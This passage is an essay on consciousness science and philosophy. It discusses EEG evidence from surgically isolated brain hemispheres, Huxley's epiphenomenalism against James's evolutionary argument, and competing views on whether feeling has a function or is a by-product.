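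Colombo and colleagues, who include Bayne, Seth and Massimini, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten children before and after such operations. Surgeons had isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The researchers measured how steeply the strength of the activity falls as its frequency rises:

power = k × fᵇ

Here f is the frequency, k is a constant and b is the spectral exponent, which is negative. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter if b is −2 and to an eighth if b is −3. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

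After surgery, all ten children had a more negative exponent on the isolated side, even though they were awake. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the exponent of the isolated cortex was typically between those of the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, while that of the connected cortex was close to the waking value. Some of these recordings were made almost three years after the operation. However, the isolated cortex differed from naturally sleeping cortex in that its slow waves were weaker and longer, and it had no sleep spindles, the brief bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

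Colombo and colleagues cautiously concluded that awareness in the isolated cortex was absent or reduced. However, slow waves do not rule out awareness. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have strong slow waves while conscious, and people woken from the deepest sleep report some experience about 30% of the time.

Brain scans are more ambiguous. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied 26 patients, eight of whom had enough undamaged tissue on the isolated side to analyse. In those eight, the default-mode network, which is active during daydreaming and remembering, still had its usual internal connections. Bauer and colleagues consider this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. It can also persist under anaesthesia and in deep sleep, so its survival is weak evidence that the isolated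 hemisphere is conscious.

Both teams suggest sending a magnetic pulse into the isolated cortex to see whether the cortex gives the complex response typical of waking or the simple one typical of deep sleep. Colombo and colleagues also note that some isolated hemispheres still receive signals from the nose. Researchers could check whether such a hemisphere responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells, though it might do so without feeling anything.

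Interpreting even a clear result would require an inference from other people's brains. That inference is reasonable for cortex, because researchers have compared these measures with what people report in many states. Nobody can calibrate a similar measure for the gut wall or the spinal cord, because no one knows of a state in which either feels anything.

### Huxley's steam whistle and James's reply

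The second assumption is that feeling does something. Huxley denied this in an 1874 lecture. Oakley and Halligan (2017) recall in *Chasing the Rainbow* that he compared consciousness to the steam whistle on a train, which accompanies the work of the engine but does not affect it. On this view, called epiphenomenalism, the brain causes experience but experience has no effects.

James replied that pleasure and pain match benefit and harm too well for this to be true. Starvation, suffocation, burns and exhaustion feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had explained the match by natural selection. James gave the example of an animal that enjoyed suffocating, which would put its head under water and die within four or five minutes. But this explanation works only if pleasure and pain affect what the animal does. If they don't, James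 saw no reason why burning couldn't feel delightful and breathing agonizing.

He knew of exceptions, such as drunkenness, which many people enjoy even though it is harmful. He thought the exceptions were experiences that were either not vital or not universal. He borrowed a remark from the physiologist Adolf Fick that if every river ran with alcohol, people would either hate it or have evolved to drink it safely.

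### If the brain does all the work

Suppose a burn causes a brain state that makes an animal pull away. Natural selection can explain why burns cause that state, since animals that pulled away survived more often. On Huxley's view, the state also causes a feeling that has no effects. If he is right, selection cannot explain why this feeling is pain, because an animal that felt delight would pull away just as fast and have just as many offspring.

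The match therefore still needs explaining even if brain states alone cause behavior. An epiphenomenalist could propose a basic law of nature that brain states that cause withdrawal also cause unpleasant feelings. This law would produce the match in every animal, but it would be a remarkable coincidence that the law paired withdrawal with unpleasant feelings rather than pleasure.

If the pain and the brain state are the same thing, there is no coincidence, because selection would have favoured the pain when it favoured the state. But then the pain does make the animal pull away, and Huxley was wrong to say it has no effects. James granted that only identity would connect feeling and nerve activity rationally, but he rejected it because he thought the two were too unlike, and he admitted that this left a difficulty for his own view. His argument is strong against the view that feeling is separate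 from the brain and has no effects, but it gives no reason to think that a separate feeling affects the nerves.

The argument also depends on knowing that people's feelings match what is good for them. If feelings affect nothing, they do not affect speech, and someone who felt delight when burned would still shout that it hurt. Other people's reports therefore could not show that the match holds for them. Each person could appeal only to their own case, and even their belief about that would come from the brain and not from the feeling. Oakley and Halligan accept that awareness does not cause people's talk about awareness. Their position is consistent, but it makes it hard to see how anyone could know that they have feelings.

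James considered another objection, based on breathing. We hardly feel free breathing, but blocked breathing is agony, so an epiphenomenalist could treat the agony as a passive sign that a nerve signal has been blocked. The air hunger that the volunteers felt when a ventilator held their breathing fixed fits this description fairly well. James answered that feeling might still matter for hesitant actions, and that hunger and sleepiness do not come from blocked movements. He also suggested that feeling originally guided breathing and that the habit then became hereditary, but biologists have since abandoned this idea of inheritance.

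Even if James was right, his argument concerns whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, not which processes people feel. High blood pressure, for example, is harmful but usually unfelt, and this neither supports nor contradicts him.

### Halligan and Oakley's rainbow

Oakley and Halligan defend a modern version of Huxley's view. They divide what people usually call consciousness into a personal narrative and personal awareness. The personal narrative is a running account of a person's thoughts, perceptions, intentions and feelings. Unconscious brain systems select its contents, mainly by their relevance to what the person is doing, and store some of them in memory. Personal awareness is the experience that accompanies this narrative. Oakley and Halligan compare it to a rainbow, which results from sunlight and raindrops but doesn't affect the weather.

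They hold that the narrative is useful because people can share it. People can tell others what they have seen or want, the others can adjust their plans, and books and customs can preserve the information. The brain leaves most of digestion and the control of individual muscles out of the narrative. This broadly fits the division between felt and unfelt processes, but the usefulness of sharing does not explain hunger well, because a solitary animal also needs to find food.

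People who doubt that feeling does anything cite experiments from the 1980s in which Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that the brain began preparing a movement before people were aware of intending it. This suggests that the intention has unconscious causes, but it could still have effects, since most causes are effects of something earlier. The experiments also involved simple movements, so they provide little evidence about whether pain keeps someone off a broken ankle.

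Halligan and Oakley also argue that awareness has no function separate from the brain, just as digestion is nothing separate from the workings of the gut. But digestion feeds the body, so if awareness relates to the brain as digestion relates to the gut, it should have effects too. *A social evolutionary purpose for consciousness*, in Interalia Magazine, argues that being conscious adds nothing to the information already in the neurons. This argument has the same problem, because if the experience is the activity of those neurons, it can add nothing to them and still do whatever they do.

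### Possible without feeling, and better with it

Most contributors to the Royal Society issue think that feeling has a function. Fitch and colleagues group the proposals by time. Some hold that consciousness prepares an animal for the future through learning, some that it helps the animal choose between needs in the moment, and some that it joins recent events into a coherent present. Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The Social Origins of Consciousness*, propose that its original function was to help animals coordinate with their group. Halligan and Oakley also emphasize social life, but Andrews and Miller attribute the social benefit to consciousness itself. In their account, separation from the group felt bad, which helped keep animals together.

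Evidence that the brain can do something unconsciously does not refute these proposals. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, distinguish epiphenomenalism from conscious inessentialism, the view that most behaviour does not require consciousness. Consciousness can help with a task without being necessary for it, just as a torch helps a person cross a dark room they could cross without one. Fitch and colleagues therefore require only that conscious processing work better on average than unconscious processing of the same kind.

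A monkey called Helen shows how hard it is to make that comparison. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey describes how she learned to avoid obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor in the seven years after surgeons removed her primary visual cortex. He thinks she had blindsight, meaning that she could see but had no visual sensations. When she was upset or frightened, she stumbled about as if blind again, so seeing without sensation may be possible but less reliable. However, the operation also removed a large part of her visual system, and that loss alone could explain the stumbling.

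Every experiment of this kind has to change the brain to remove a feeling. If the animal then does worse, an epiphenomenalist can always attribute the difference to the change in the brain. Such experiments can therefore show whether the brain processes that come with feeling are useful, but not whether a feeling separate from those processes would add anything. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues adopt the idea that consciousness has a function as a working hypothesis because it leads to experiments, which is a good reason to investigate the idea but not evidence that it is true.

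### By-product or adaptation

Feeling could also affect behaviour without having evolved for that purpose. The redness of blood is a by-product of the chemistry that carries oxygen, but it makes blushes visible, and other people react to them. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) describes several ways a trait can evolve. The table applies them to hunger.

| Origin | What it would mean for the feeling of hunger | Does the feeling affect eating? |
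|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Animals that felt hunger fed themselves better and left more offspring | It did in the past, and probably still does |
| Exaptation | Feeling evolved for something else and later became useful for eating | Yes |
| By-product | The feeling came with a useful signal but was not itself selected | Possibly |
| Accident | The feeling arose and persisted by chance | Possibly |

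Humphrey assumes that something as surprising as phenomenal consciousness can hardly be a by-product. He thinks it makes animals' experiences matter to them, and points to a man with blindsight who could locate objects but did not regard this ability as his own. Mikhalevich, more cautiously, argues that a complex trait that burdens an organism probably evolved for a reason, but that nobody has shown that experience adds any burden to the brain processes behind it. She does not treat the by-product explanation as the default either, because its supporters would have to show how experience is tied to a trait that evolution did select.

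One candidate for that trait is valence. An animal that registers hunger as bad and eating as good can choose between food and safety, so selection could have favoured valence directly. Solms claims that valence is inherently subjective, which implies that valence and experience are a single trait. If so, selection favoured both. If they are two traits, experience may be a by-product of valence. Finding an animal with valence but no experience would show that they are separate, but researchers would need a way to tell that an animal feels nothing while it seeks food and avoids injury.
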